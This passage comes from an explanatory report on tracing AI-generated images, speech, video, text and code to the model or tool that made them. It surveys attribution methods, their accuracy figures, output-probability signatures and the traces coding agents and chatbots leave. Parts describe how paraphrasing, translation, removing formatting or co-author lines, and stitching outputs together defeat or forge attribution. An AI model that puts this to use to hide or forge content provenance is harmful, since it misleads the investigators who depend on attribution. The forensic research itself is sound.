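Livne and colleagues avoid the candidate's weights altogether. Their method, Raw-Patch Attribution or RPA, needs only the questioned picture and a network that has trained on pictures from each candidate. RPA cuts the picture into patches of 64 × 64 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 picture gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. A small network with 5.9 million parameters gives each patch a score for every candidate model. RPA averages the scores and names the model with the highest average:

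average score of model k = (1 / 256) × Σᵢ scoreₖ(patch i)

If a side of the picture is not a multiple of 64, the patches at the edge overlap and count for correspondingly less.

A small patch shows almost nothing of the subject, so the network has to rely on texture, and a picture supplies many patches, so errors average out. The classifier was right 91.9% of the time with a single patch, which is 0.4% of the picture, 98.2% with sixteen patches and 98.9% with all 256. In a separate test with less training data and 20 generators, a network that took in each picture whole was right 51.7% of the time, against 98.6% for the version with 64-pixel patches. Large pretrained image models didn't help either. Feeding the classifier the output of CLIP instead of raw pixels lowered its accuracy from 91.3% to 55.6%, probably because CLIP keeps the meaning of a picture and drops the texture.

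The main tests, in 2026, used two collections, with 750 training pictures and 400 test pictures per model. DRAGON has pictures from 25 recent models, all given the same captions, and about ten of the models share one autoencoder. OpenFake has pictures from 27 open and commercial models, including GPT Image 1, Imagen 4 and Midjourney 7. Its pictures come from the web, with varied prompts and unknown settings. RPA was right for 98.9% of DRAGON pictures and 95.0% of OpenFake pictures. The best earlier black-box method, DE-FAKE, reached 62.0% and 57.3%, even though it also uses the prompt.

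Livne and colleagues also compared RPA with reconstruction methods on eight open models. Each method had to choose which of two candidate models had made a picture. RPA was right 99.5% of the time, AEDR 95.1%, and LatentTracer, a successor to RONAN that searches among latents, 70.3%. RPA took about 3 milliseconds per picture, AEDR 0.27 seconds and LatentTracer 24 seconds. With eight candidates, AEDR's time rose to 1.87 seconds because it has to try each one, while RPA's stayed the same. The comparison is slightly loose because the researchers took the rivals' accuracy from the AEDR paper and regenerated its pictures for their own test. RPA was trained on 350 pictures from each of the eight models, and it would need training pictures from a newly released model before it could recognize that model's output. An analyst with the new model's weights could run a reconstruction test after a short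 calibration.

### Compression and resizing

The first version of RPA relies mostly on fine detail, which compression and blurring remove. The researchers therefore trained a second version on extra copies of each picture, each with one kind of damage: JPEG compression at quality 60 to 90, blur, or shrinking to between 384 and 768 pixels. This version was right on 98.0% of undamaged DRAGON pictures, 0.9 percentage points below the first. Its accuracy declined gradually under compression, resizing, blur and cropping, and heavy blur reduced it most.

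The second version seems to have learned a coarser form of the fingerprint. When the researchers removed the finest half of the spectrum from the test pictures, the first version was right on 13.8% of them and the second on 83.3%. When they removed the coarsest half, the first was right on 46.1% and the second on 27.6%. A fingerprint thus extends over several scales, and the training pictures determine which scales a classifier uses.

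The tests applied one kind of damage at a time. Pictures from social media have usually gone through several, so accuracy on them is probably lower. Livne and colleagues did not test deliberate removal of the marks.

### Models that the classifier has never seen

Public sites host hundreds of thousands of model versions, so the true source of a picture will often be missing from any list of candidates. To test RPA in this situation, the researchers trained it on 17 of the 27 OpenFake models, chosen at random, and kept the other 10 unseen. They had RPA answer "unknown" whenever its highest score was too low, and repeated the test with five random splits.

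The summary measure, AU-OSCR, is the area under a curve that plots the share of known models' pictures RPA attributes correctly against the share of unseen models' pictures it wrongly accepts, as the threshold varies. A perfect method would score 1. RPA averaged 0.875 and scored 0.918 on its best split.

Results varied widely around the average. The table shows how often RPA recognised pictures from some of the models as unknown when those models were left out of training, with the threshold set to accept 95% of pictures from known models.

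| Model absent from training | Pictures rejected as unknown (%) |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96 |
| GPT Image 1 | 77 |
| Midjourney 7 | 69 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 49 |
| SDXL | 41 |
| SDXL Juggernaut (a fine-tuned SDXL) | 18 |
| Grok 2 | 13 |
| DALL·E 3 | 3 |
| Midjourney 6 | 3 |

Over all five splits, RPA rejected about 52% of the pictures from unseen models and wrongly attributed the other 48% to models on its list. A picture from a listed model is therefore only about twice as likely to pass the threshold as one from an unlisted model (95 / 48). Passing is weak evidence that the true source is on the list, even though accuracy on the known models is 95%.

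Most errors involve related models, since fine-tuned models carry their family's fingerprint. Midjourney 6 was not recognised as unknown when Midjourney 7 was among the known models. DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 were also missed, although the collection contains no close relative of either, so images from a model without close relatives can also be falsely attributed. Reconstruction methods have the same weakness. *DNA* left one version out of each model family, and its method recognised only 20.3% of the pictures from those versions as coming from an unknown version, again while accepting 95% of the pictures from known ones.

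It is safer to infer a generator's family than its exact version. On both collections, about 85% of RPA's errors in the closed-set tests were confusions within a family or between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. The network also groups models by ancestry, although it was not told which were related. Clustering the 27 OpenFake models by their average features grouped the five SDXL variants together, as well as seven of the eight models in the Flux family, including HiDream, which reuses the Flux autoencoder. The exception was Flux 1.1 Pro, so family membership isn't always visible.

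### The model or its settings

DRAGON's images were all generated with one fixed configuration per model. If one model always ran for 50 steps and another for 28, RPA could have learned to recognize the number of steps as well as the model. OpenFake's settings are unknown. Livne and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the fingerprint comes from the weights and how much from choices such as the sampler, the number of steps, the numerical precision or how strictly the model follows the prompt.

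Xu and colleagues had already studied which settings can be identified from an image. They kept the generator fixed, changed one setting at a time, and trained a new classifier for each setting.

| What the classifier had to name | Options | Guessing (%) | Classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler, Stable Diffusion | 8 | 12.5 | 20.2 |
| Number of steps, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 10 | 10 | 26.0 |
| Number of steps, SDXL | 10 | 10 | 56.6 |
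| Seed, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 10 | 10 | 98.8 |
| Seed, SDXL | 10 | 10 | 99.9 |

The seed was by far the easiest to identify, because finished images keep some resemblance to their starting noise, but the classifier chose only among ten seeds from its training data. The sampler was barely detectable. The number of steps was easiest to identify when it was small, likely because too few steps visibly degrade the image.

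These results suggest that settings leave a fainter mark than the model itself, since the same type of classifier could tell 12 generators and real photographs apart with 90% accuracy. They don't show that settings have no effect on RPA, because RPA uses finer texture than Xu and colleagues' classifier did. *DNA* provides some evidence that reconstruction still works when settings change. Wang and colleagues changed the sampler and the number of steps for SDXL, and the combined accuracy stayed between 84.3% and 87.9%, compared with 87.1% at the default settings. But their method runs the candidate models instead of learning from pictures, so a classifier could behave differently.

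RPA's best evidence that its attributions don't depend on generation settings is indirect. The researchers took the network trained on OpenFake and refitted only its last layer to DRAGON's 25 models. It was right 96.6% of the time, so its features were not specific to OpenFake's settings, but the refitted layer could have learned DRAGON's settings. A direct test would train on images made with one configuration and test on images made with another. Without that test, changing the sampler might still change which model an image is attributed to.

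### Editing after generation

Many people touch up generated pictures with a second tool, which may leave its own marks. Xu and colleagues redrew parts of their test pictures with two such tools and ran their best classifier again. It had been right for 91.0% of the unedited pictures.

| Share of the picture redrawn | SDXL Inpainting (% correct) | Photoshop Generative Fill (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
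| Up to 15% | 65.0 | 88.2 |
| 15–30% | 61.6 | 85.4 |
| 30–60% | 55.6 | 71.9 |

The researchers think that the SDXL tool did more harm because SDXL was itself one of the candidates, so an edited Midjourney picture could look like an SDXL one. The tool may also have passed the whole picture through SDXL's autoencoder, altering pixels outside the edited area. That would explain why redrawing less than 15% of a picture caused a 26-point drop, while Photoshop's small edits caused a drop of less than three points.

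They also enlarged 30 pictures fourfold with Magnific AI, a tool that adds invented detail throughout an image. Choosing among three generators, the classifier identified the right one for 70% of these pictures, down from 93%. With so few pictures, the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower.

An analyst who expects a particular kind of processing can train a classifier to handle it. In another test, Xu and colleagues ran every picture through SDXL's encoder, backbone and decoder, which gives them all SDXL's fine detail, and then trained a new classifier on the processed pictures. Its accuracy was only slightly lower. The original generator evidently leaves marks that survive a pass through another model, but a classifier that has not been trained to detect them will miss them.

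### Adding a model from a few samples

New generators appear faster than anyone can collect thousands of labelled pictures from each. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces classification with a search. Its method, LIDA, keeps a database with a few pictures from each generator, finds the one most similar to the questioned picture, and attributes the questioned picture to the same generator. To add a generator, an analyst adds a few of its pictures to the database.

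LIDA compares only the three lowest-order bits of each eight-bit colour value in an image. If all three are zero, it sets that colour channel to zero at that pixel, and otherwise to full brightness. This hides most of the subject and exposes the noise. A network first learns from real photographs processed this way, then adapts to a few generated samples. The low-order bits are among the first things that JPEG compression changes.

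*Which Model Generated This Image?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents OCC-CLIP, a method that learns to recognise one model from about 50 of its pictures, without access to the model itself. In the main test, it distinguished Stable Diffusion's pictures from those of seven other generators with an average AUC of 0.95.

LIDA and OCC-CLIP both did badly when Livne and colleagues ran them on larger sets of newer models. LIDA identified the right model for 24.0% of DRAGON pictures and OCC-CLIP for 8.6%, where guessing gives 4%. An AUC of 0.95 is compatible with 8.6% accuracy because choosing among 25 models is much harder than comparing two. If the right model outscored each wrong one 95% of the time, independently, it would outscore all 24 only 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). Many of DRAGON's models are closely related, which would lower this further.

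RPA can also learn from a few samples by refitting only its last layer. On nine older generators, with ten labelled images from each, it attributed 72% of images correctly, compared with 54% for LIDA. With one labelled image from each, the figures were about 50% and 40%. Attribution from a handful of samples gives an investigator a lead but little more, even for the older generators in this test.

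### Speech

Speech synthesis often has two stages. An acoustic model turns text into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. The vocoder expands each column of the spectrogram into hundreds of sound samples, which can leave a regular pattern like the one an image decoder can leave when it enlarges a latent. The acoustic model can leave marks in the rhythm and pitch of the speech.

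Recent results for speech look better than those for images, including on unseen systems. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) tested a classifier on MLAAD v9, a multilingual collection of synthetic speech. In a closed set, it correctly classified 99.76% of recordings. With the threshold set to accept 95% of recordings from known systems, it wrongly accepted 2.04% of those from unseen ones, a ratio of about 47 to one. RPA's comparable ratio for images was about two to one. Some of the difference may arise because the paper groups systems by architecture, which probably puts similar systems in one class and so removes the hardest distinctions. The test also covers a single collection, whereas fraud investigators often receive phone recordings. TRIDENT, the voice-tracing method described earlier, lost accuracy over a mobile call, and a fingerprint in the finest detail of the sound could suffer more.

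FLAME, from *Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026), learns to match recordings with written technical descriptions, such as the name of the acoustic model, the vocoder and the typical flaws of the pitch. An analyst could then attribute a recording to a system that was missing from training, using only a description of that system. For this to work, someone must know how the system works, which is rarely the case for commercial services. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) makes the decision easier to check. Its network compares parts of the questioned spectrogram with typical examples it has learned for each system, so the parts that matched are the explanation. Many other systems use a second method to explain a verdict afterwards, and that explanation may not reflect how the classifier reached it.

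### Video

Video contains the same traces as still images, plus traces of movement, such as small inconsistencies between frames. Compression is also harsher, because video formats store many frames only as changes from their neighbours. Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (*SAGA*, 2025) trained a classifier on both image and movement traces. A pretrained image model summarises each frame, and a second network analyses relationships within frames and then between them. Few videos are labelled by generator, so the network first learns to separate real videos from generated ones, for which labels are plentiful. It then learns to identify individual generators from only 0.5% of the labelled examples, roughly 8,000 videos.

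In this second step, the training pushes each video away from the most similar video by a different generator. In a test on real videos and videos from 19 generators, this raised the share of videos the classifier matched to the right source from 55.1% to 95.0%, close to the 97.4% it reached with all the labels.

The 95.0% is probably partly due to the large number of real videos, which the classifier recognised almost perfectly. The plain average over the 19 generators is 88.5%. The classifier did worst on DynamiCrafter (56.6%) and OpenAI's Sora (73.3%). The Sora percentages in the paper are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the test probably included only about 15 Sora videos, too few for a reliable estimate. SAGA did better on coarser questions, naming the right development team for 97.8% of videos and the right version of the underlying Stable Diffusion model for 98.5%. Those answers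 would still help an investigator when two generators are too similar to tell apart. All 19 generators are from 2024 or earlier.

*Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of reference videos to trace a video to its source without training. For every frame, the method rounds the colour values at several levels of coarseness and keeps what the rounding removed. It adds the changes in this residue from frame to frame, then searches for the most similar reference video. With only a few reference videos for each source, the best match was right 32.8% of the time over eight generators and real videos, compared with 11% for guessing and 29.5% for the best rival method. It matched only 8.5% of real videos correctly, so it would often attribute an authentic recording to a generator.

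*SWIFT* (2026) instead uses reconstruction in a window that slides along the video, and reports an average accuracy of 94% on five recent generators. For some of them it reached about 90% without any sample videos. The two tests used different generators and different numbers of candidates, so the 33% and 94% figures aren't directly comparable. Still, SWIFT's result fits the pattern in images, where running the candidate model reveals more than comparing a few samples of its output, as long as the analyst has the model and a file close to the original.

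## Telling which language model wrote a text or a program

Stylometry, the statistical study of style, compares texts by their word choice, grammar and layout. Researchers used it on human authors long before language models existed.

### Why models write differently

A model's text is a series of random draws from its probabilities, so two models leave different traces wherever their probabilities differ. If an analyst could run candidate models A and B with the right prompt, the evidence in a text of n tokens would be:

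log likelihood ratio = Σₜ log( p_A(yₜ | prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p_B(yₜ | prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Each token adds a little evidence. If the average token adds 0.02 to the natural log of the likelihood ratio in favour of model A, 50 tokens give a likelihood ratio of about 3 and 300 tokens give about 400. Analysts rarely have both the prompt and the models, so most methods train a classifier on sample texts instead.

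Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, studied where the differences between models' texts come from. They had six open models of about the same size, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2, continue many web pages from their first 50 characters. A classifier trained on a million texts per model identified the correct model 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A simpler classifier that only counted tokens reached 49.2%. Some of the revealing tokens reflect the training data. For example, Sarashina2, a model from Japan, often wrote "XXXX", which web pages use to hide telephone numbers.

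The researchers then trained their own models on the same 100 billion tokens and varied one thing at a time. Each test had three candidates, so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| What differed between the three models | Token counts only (% correct) | Full classifier (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 39.0 | 55.6 |
| Learning rate (the size of each training step) | 39.4 | 49.4 |
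| Random seed (starting weights and order of the data) | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) | 37.9 | 43.0 |
| Starting weights only | 38.0 | 39.9 |

Suzuki and colleagues call these unintended differences natural fingerprints. The fingerprints caused by the seed are faint, and they grew fainter as the researchers extended training to a trillion tokens. Commercial models usually differ from each other in data, size and fine-tuning, so their fingerprints are much stronger than those in the table.

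### Ordinary answers from eight models

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, October 2026) tested attribution among eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Each model answered 799 prompts, and about 95% of the answers were longer than 50 words. The study used three kinds of features. Layout features cover length, headings, lists and punctuation. Word features are weighted counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The third kind is a numerical summary of each answer's meaning, produced by a separate model. The last column of the table adds grammatical features to these three.

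The researchers repeated the test after removing or rewriting parts of the answers. Guessing gives 12.5%.

| Version of the answers | Layout (%) | Words (%) | Meaning (%) | Everything combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52.4 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Opening and closing words and formatting removed | 41.9 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| Also lower case, without punctuation | 25.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
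| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 50.9 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 77.9 |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| Fully paraphrased, lower case, without punctuation | 23.1 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

Word choice provides most of the evidence of which model wrote an answer, and much of that evidence remains after another language model paraphrases the whole answer. Layout provides less evidence and is easy to remove.

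Accuracy depends heavily on the length of the text. On answers altered as in the last row, it was about 27% with 50 words from the end and about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle. If the errors are spread evenly over the seven wrong models, 22% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is hardly any evidence. Threats and scam messages are often that short, though they are easier to attribute if the sender leaves the text unaltered.

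The task affects accuracy even more. The researchers trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which they wrote themselves. It was right for 95.3% of answers that argued or gave advice, 87.8% of creative pieces and 84.7% of explanations, but for only 35.9% of answers that rewrote a given text and 39.4% of those that combined given sources. In such tasks, including polishing a draft, the user supplies most of the content, which leaves the model fewer choices.

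Attribution works poorly across languages. The researchers translated the prompts into Persian and Chinese, trained the classifier on answers in one language and tested it on answers in another. Accuracy was 39.0% from English to Chinese, 34.8% from English to Persian and 19.7% from Persian to English. Someone hiding a text's origin would translate the finished answer, which the researchers did not test, so these figures are only a rough guide to that case.

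Knowing the prompt makes it easier to tell which model wrote an answer. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the meaning summaries of all eight models' answers and subtracted that average from each summary, which removes whatever the prompt dictates. Accuracy based on meaning rose from 66.0% to 83.8% on unaltered English answers, and from English to Chinese it rose from 40.2% to 59.1%. An analyst who has recovered a prompt could therefore run it through every candidate model and compare the answers.

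### Later versions of the same model

Providers replace their models every few months, so a classifier soon has to identify text from versions it wasn't trained on. Ko, Lee and colleagues measured how well this works in *Who's Behind the Text?* in October 2026, using five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained on one version from each family, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and tested on three later versions, such as GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.6. The texts were 90 to 220 words of continuous prose without headings or lists, so layout provided few clues.

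Their method, ATLAS, adapts a 7-billion-parameter language model to each family in turn. The adapted copies then estimate how probable each token of the questioned text is for each family. ATLAS scores each family k on each token:

scoreₖ = Πⱼ min( pₖ(token) / pⱼ(token), 1 )

The product runs over the rival families j. ATLAS also computes softened versions of this score, averages all the scores over the text, and names the family with the highest average.

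The cap at 1 keeps a few odd tokens from deciding the result. Suppose there are only two families, and family A gives a token a probability of 0.2 where family B gives it 0.1. A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. An unusual name might have a probability of 0.0001 under A and 0.1 under B. If ATLAS added up log likelihood ratios, that name would cancel ten tokens like the first, but with the cap it cancels only two. In one comparison, the capped scores raised accuracy on later versions from 78.2% to 82.8%.

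| What changed between training and test | ATLAS (% correct) | Best rival (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Kind of text and system prompt | 98.0 | 95.3 |
| Model version | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Kind of text, system prompt and version | 74.3 | 65.3 |

Testing on a new kind of text with a new system prompt lowered ATLAS's score by less than two points. The new system prompt only gave the model a role, such as a patent specialist, and kept the rules on length and layout. An operator who prescribes a house style might make the model harder to identify.

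New versions weakened attribution far more. If errors are spread evenly over the four wrong families, the likelihood ratio of an attribution is about 1,400 when nothing changes and about 12 when everything changes. Using the first figure for a text from a newer version would overstate the evidence more than a hundredfold.

ATLAS probably beats the eight-model classifier on familiar versions partly because it trained on about 30,000 texts per family, compared with roughly 640 per model, and had fewer candidates to choose from. Both studies fixed the sampling temperature, at 0.7 for ATLAS and 1.0 for the eight models, so neither shows how accurate the classifiers are when a user changes it.

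### Relatives and look-alikes

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. When Modarres and colleagues compared Llama models in pairs, their combined classifier was right 61–72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Two generations of Llama were often easier to separate than two sizes of the same generation.

They also tested fine-tuning, using LoRA, a method that stores the changes to a model's weights separately. This let them apply the same changes at different strengths α:

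weights = original weights + α × learned changes

As α rose from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned models became steadily easier to tell from the original. Neighbouring strengths were hard to distinguish, and for Llama accuracy stayed close to chance at most strengths. A classifier may therefore detect that someone has altered a model but not identify which of several similar alterations they used.

Distillation, in which developers train a model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), makes model families harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues could tell students from their teachers in 75–99.6% of cases, depending on the pair. But students resemble their teachers more than they resemble other families. When Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six students with known teachers, it attributed between 63% and 94% of the texts from each student to the teacher's family. ATLAS classified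 two students of GPT as GPT although their developers had started from different base models.

This resemblance could mislead an investigator. When the only candidates were GPT, Claude and Gemini, ATLAS attributed to Claude 93.8% of texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85.2% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7% of those by GLM 5.2. It attributed 90.6% of texts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. None of these models has a publicly established teacher, and they may have picked up the style in other ways, such as from model-written text on the web.

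ATLAS could label a text as fitting no family, but it did so for at most 0.4% of the texts from each of these models. For two less similar models, Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.0-8B, it did so for 68% and 75% of the texts. So even when ATLAS confidently attributes a text to Claude, the text may have come from one of several other models that write like Claude.

### Programs

A model has less freedom in code than in prose, since the program has to compile and do its job, but it can still vary names, comments and the choice between equivalent constructions. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) note that a classifier could tell apart 1,600 human programmers with 92% accuracy in 2015. To test whether models are as recognisable as human programmers, they built LLM-AuthorBench, a set of 32,000 compilable C programs by eight models.

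Their classifier, CodeT5-Authorship, reached 95.40% accuracy on five of the eight models: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. This test left out Qwen2.5 and two close relatives of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so a test with all eight would probably be harder. In a separate test with only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the classifier told them apart with 97.56% accuracy.

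Comments were the strongest single clue. Removing them lowered the accuracy of BERT, a general-purpose text classifier, from 92.7% to 85.5% in the five-model test. In the two-model test, measures of program structure, such as the depth of nested loops, changed the accuracy of the simpler classifiers by no more than about 0.4 points.

The 95.40% figure may also overstate the classifier's accuracy somewhat. The 4,000 tasks came from 300 templates, such as sorting an array of a given size with bubble sort, so each model answered about 13 variants of every template. The researchers trained on 80% of the programs and tested on the rest. If they split them at random, nearly every test program had close variants in the training data, and the classifier could learn how GPT-4.1 writes a bubble sort in particular. They also tried the classifier on code from new templates, but they report only its confidence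 on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 output (99% and 100%), not its accuracy over a larger set.

### Separating the task from the model

In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing on 228 programming tasks that they kept out of training. Their dataset contains 91,804 solutions by DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT to tasks from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. All four models solved the same tasks in C, Go, Java and Python, once with comments and once without.

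Their method, DCAN, assumes that the numerical summary of a program is the sum of a part that the task dictates and a part that the model adds:

model part = summary of the program − task part

DCAN uses one network to estimate the task part. During training, a penalty pushes this network to give similar estimates for different models' solutions to the same task. DCAN then classifies the model part.

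The separation seems to work, since on Java code without comments the task part alone identified the model 24.9% of the time, almost exactly the rate of guessing. But it improved accuracy only slightly, from 92.7% with the undivided summary to 93.2% with the model part. Most of DCAN's accuracy therefore comes from the pretrained network that summarises the code.

The table shows DCAN's accuracy with four candidates. For the last two columns, the researchers trained it only on the other three languages.

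| Language | Without comments (%) | With comments (%) | Language absent from training, without comments (%) | Language absent from training, with comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 96.2 | 98.0 | 90.3 | 94.9 |
| Go | 96.3 | 99.1 | 83.9 | 96.7 |
| Java | 93.2 | 98.2 | 84.9 | 90.3 |
| Python | 85.3 | 98.2 | 69.7 | 93.5 |

Comments help most when the programming language is unfamiliar to the classifier, probably because each model writes comments in much the same English whatever the programming language. Python without comments was the hardest case, perhaps because its fixed indentation and short idioms leave less room for models to differ in style.

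### Two programs with the same result

These two Python functions both turn the numbers 7 and 42 into the text "0007-0042":

```python
def format_codes(numbers):
    # Convert each number to a string and pad it to four digits
    padded_codes = []
    for number in numbers:
        padded_codes.append(str(number).zfill(4))
    return "-".join(padded_codes)
```

```python
def format_codes(nums):
    return "-".join(f"{n:04d}" for n in nums)  # pad each number
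```

A classifier could use several differences between them.

| Feature | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 6 | 2 |
| Average length of variable names | 8.3 letters | 2.5 letters |
| Method of padding | `zfill` | format string |
| Loop | written out | inside the expression |
| Comment | own line, 12 words | end of a line, 3 words |

Guo and colleagues found some of the same contrasts. In the examples they examined, Claude and DeepSeek used `zfill` more often, while ChatGPT and Qwen used format strings more often. DeepSeek wrote more descriptive comments and usually put them on their own line, while ChatGPT wrote shorter ones and put more of them at the end of a line. The first program therefore looks more like DeepSeek's work and the second more like ChatGPT's.

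To see how such clues combine, take an invented example in which DeepSeek uses `zfill` three times as often as ChatGPT in this situation, long variable names twice as often, and comments on their own line 1.5 times as often. If the clues are independent, the likelihood ratio for the first program is 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9. If both models were equally likely beforehand, the probability that DeepSeek wrote it is 90%. Deleting the comment lowers the probability to 86%, and shortening the names as well lowers it to 75%. Real clues are rarely independent, and the user may have asked for format strings in the prompt.

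### From benchmark to repository

The programs in both studies are short answers to isolated tasks, unlike code in a real repository. A model that edits an existing project often has to follow the project's naming rules, and many teams run automatic formatters that erase differences in layout. One file may also mix work by several people and models. But a repository offers evidence that an isolated program lacks, such as commit messages and pull requests.

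All of these results also come from closed sets. Bisztray and colleagues did not test code from unseen models or deliberately disguised code. They cite an earlier attack on classifiers that tell human programmers apart, in which small edits misled the classifier in 99% of attempts.

Most of the models are also out of date. LLM-AuthorBench covers models from 2025 or earlier, and Guo and colleagues cite reports from 2023 and 2024 for the models they used. Neither study tested whether a classifier recognises the next version of a model. If code behaves as prose did in the ATLAS tests, accuracy on the new version would drop considerably.

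### Signatures in output probabilities

Someone who can query a model can collect many more samples than an investigator who has only found a text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. The tester asks questions that call for a single-token answer, repeats each many times, and compares the answer frequencies with those from a trusted copy of the model. The service passes if the average difference is below a threshold.

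A service that returns its probabilities allows a stricter test. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, showed that these numbers follow a geometric rule that is unique to each model. Just before the output, nearly all language models rescale their internal state x to a fixed length, which can be taken as 1. They then stretch, shift and rotate the result to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

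x̂ = x / ‖x‖

scores = W(γ × x̂ + β)

Here γ, β and W are fixed numbers that the model learned in training. Every possible x̂ lies on the surface of a sphere, so every possible set of scores lies on the surface of a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Someone who knows γ, β and W can work backwards from the scores to x̂ and check whether its length is 1.

In two dimensions, suppose the model multiplies the first number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The output (1.8, 0.8) came from (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so it fits the model. The output (2.0, 0.8) would have come from (0.67, 0.8), which has length 1.04, so a different model produced it. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and an output from the wrong model practically never fits. Finlayson and colleagues tested four open models and found that the true source always fitted best by several orders of magnitude, even compared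 with a slightly earlier version of the same model.

This test needs more than the text itself. A model gives some probability to every token, so almost any sentence could have come from almost any model. The ellipse constrains the exact probabilities of all the tokens the model could have chosen, but a finished text records only the tokens it did choose. In October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that returned these probabilities, and only for a few models.

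The claim of forgery resistance rests on the cost of finding the ellipse. With d dimensions, a forger needs about d(d + 3)/2 outputs to determine it:

4,096 × 4,099 / 2 = 8,394,752 outputs

That number is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At September 2025 prices, the researchers estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. Extrapolating from far smaller cases, they estimated that their method would take thousands of years to fit the ellipse to the larger model's outputs, but they do not rule out a faster method. The protection applies only to models whose weights are secret, since anyone who has the weights can calculate the ellipse.

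A forger might not need the ellipse. They could save genuine outputs from the model and string them together so that the most probable tokens spell out a new sentence, and each output would pass the test. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could check the sequence against a log of everything the provider has generated, or test whether each set of probabilities fits the words before it, as prompt-recovery methods do.

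They propose the signature for disputes between a user and a provider. The provider would give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could check whether the model had produced the probabilities the user recorded. Any change to the model or its outputs breaks the signature, so the researchers do not count it as a fingerprint.

In June 2026, *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* proposed a signature based on the order in which a model ranks the possible tokens. Its proof puts forging this signature in a class of problems that computer scientists consider intractable, whereas the work needed to find a model's ellipse grows only as a power of the model's dimensions. But the proof concerns reconstructing a model's parameters, and for both signatures it remains an open question whether someone could forge individual outputs without doing that.

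## Traces left by coding agents and other tools around the model

People usually use a model through a chat window, an editor or a coding agent, and these tools add things to its output. Some of these additions name the tool. When none do, an analyst has to rely on patterns typical of the tool, such as the length of its messages.

### Co-author lines in code

Developers save changes to a repository as commits, each with a short message describing the change. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, they often submit several commits together as a pull request, which has its own title and description. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ends its commit messages with a line crediting it as co-author. According to the blog VelvetShark, the line gives the exact model, for example "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5". A classifier would have difficulty identifying the exact model from style alone.

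One setting turns off the line that credits a coding agent in a commit. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the line is free text that users can change or leave empty, and Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) notes that administrators could not enforce it in March 2026. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that users and administrators can switch the line off in the Cursor editor, and that Microsoft's Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting GitHub's Copilot in three consecutive releases. A rise or fall in the number of these lines may therefore reflect a new default rather than a change in how much code agents write.

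The tool adds the line on purpose, so the line is closer to a watermark than to a trace, but no key or signature protects it. Anyone can delete it or type it under a commit they wrote by hand. The line is still good evidence of the tool's use when nobody had a reason to fake it, but its absence is weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

### Codes and tags in pasted text

Chatbots also leave traces by accident. ChatGPT marks each source it cites with a short code, which the chat window displays as a link. When someone copies the answer into another program, the code sometimes appears in the pasted text. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide by volunteers who clean up AI-generated articles, calls such codes an unambiguous sign and notes that every chatbot has its own pattern. The Decoder dates the best-known code, `turn0search0`, to February 2025.

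| Residue in the text | Tool that leaves it |
|---|---|
| `turn0search0`, with numbers that rise through the text | ChatGPT |
| `oaicite` or `attributableIndex` | ChatGPT |
| `attached_file:1` in square brackets | possibly only Perplexity |
| `grok_card` tags after citations | Grok |
| `utm_source=openai` at the end of a link | ChatGPT |

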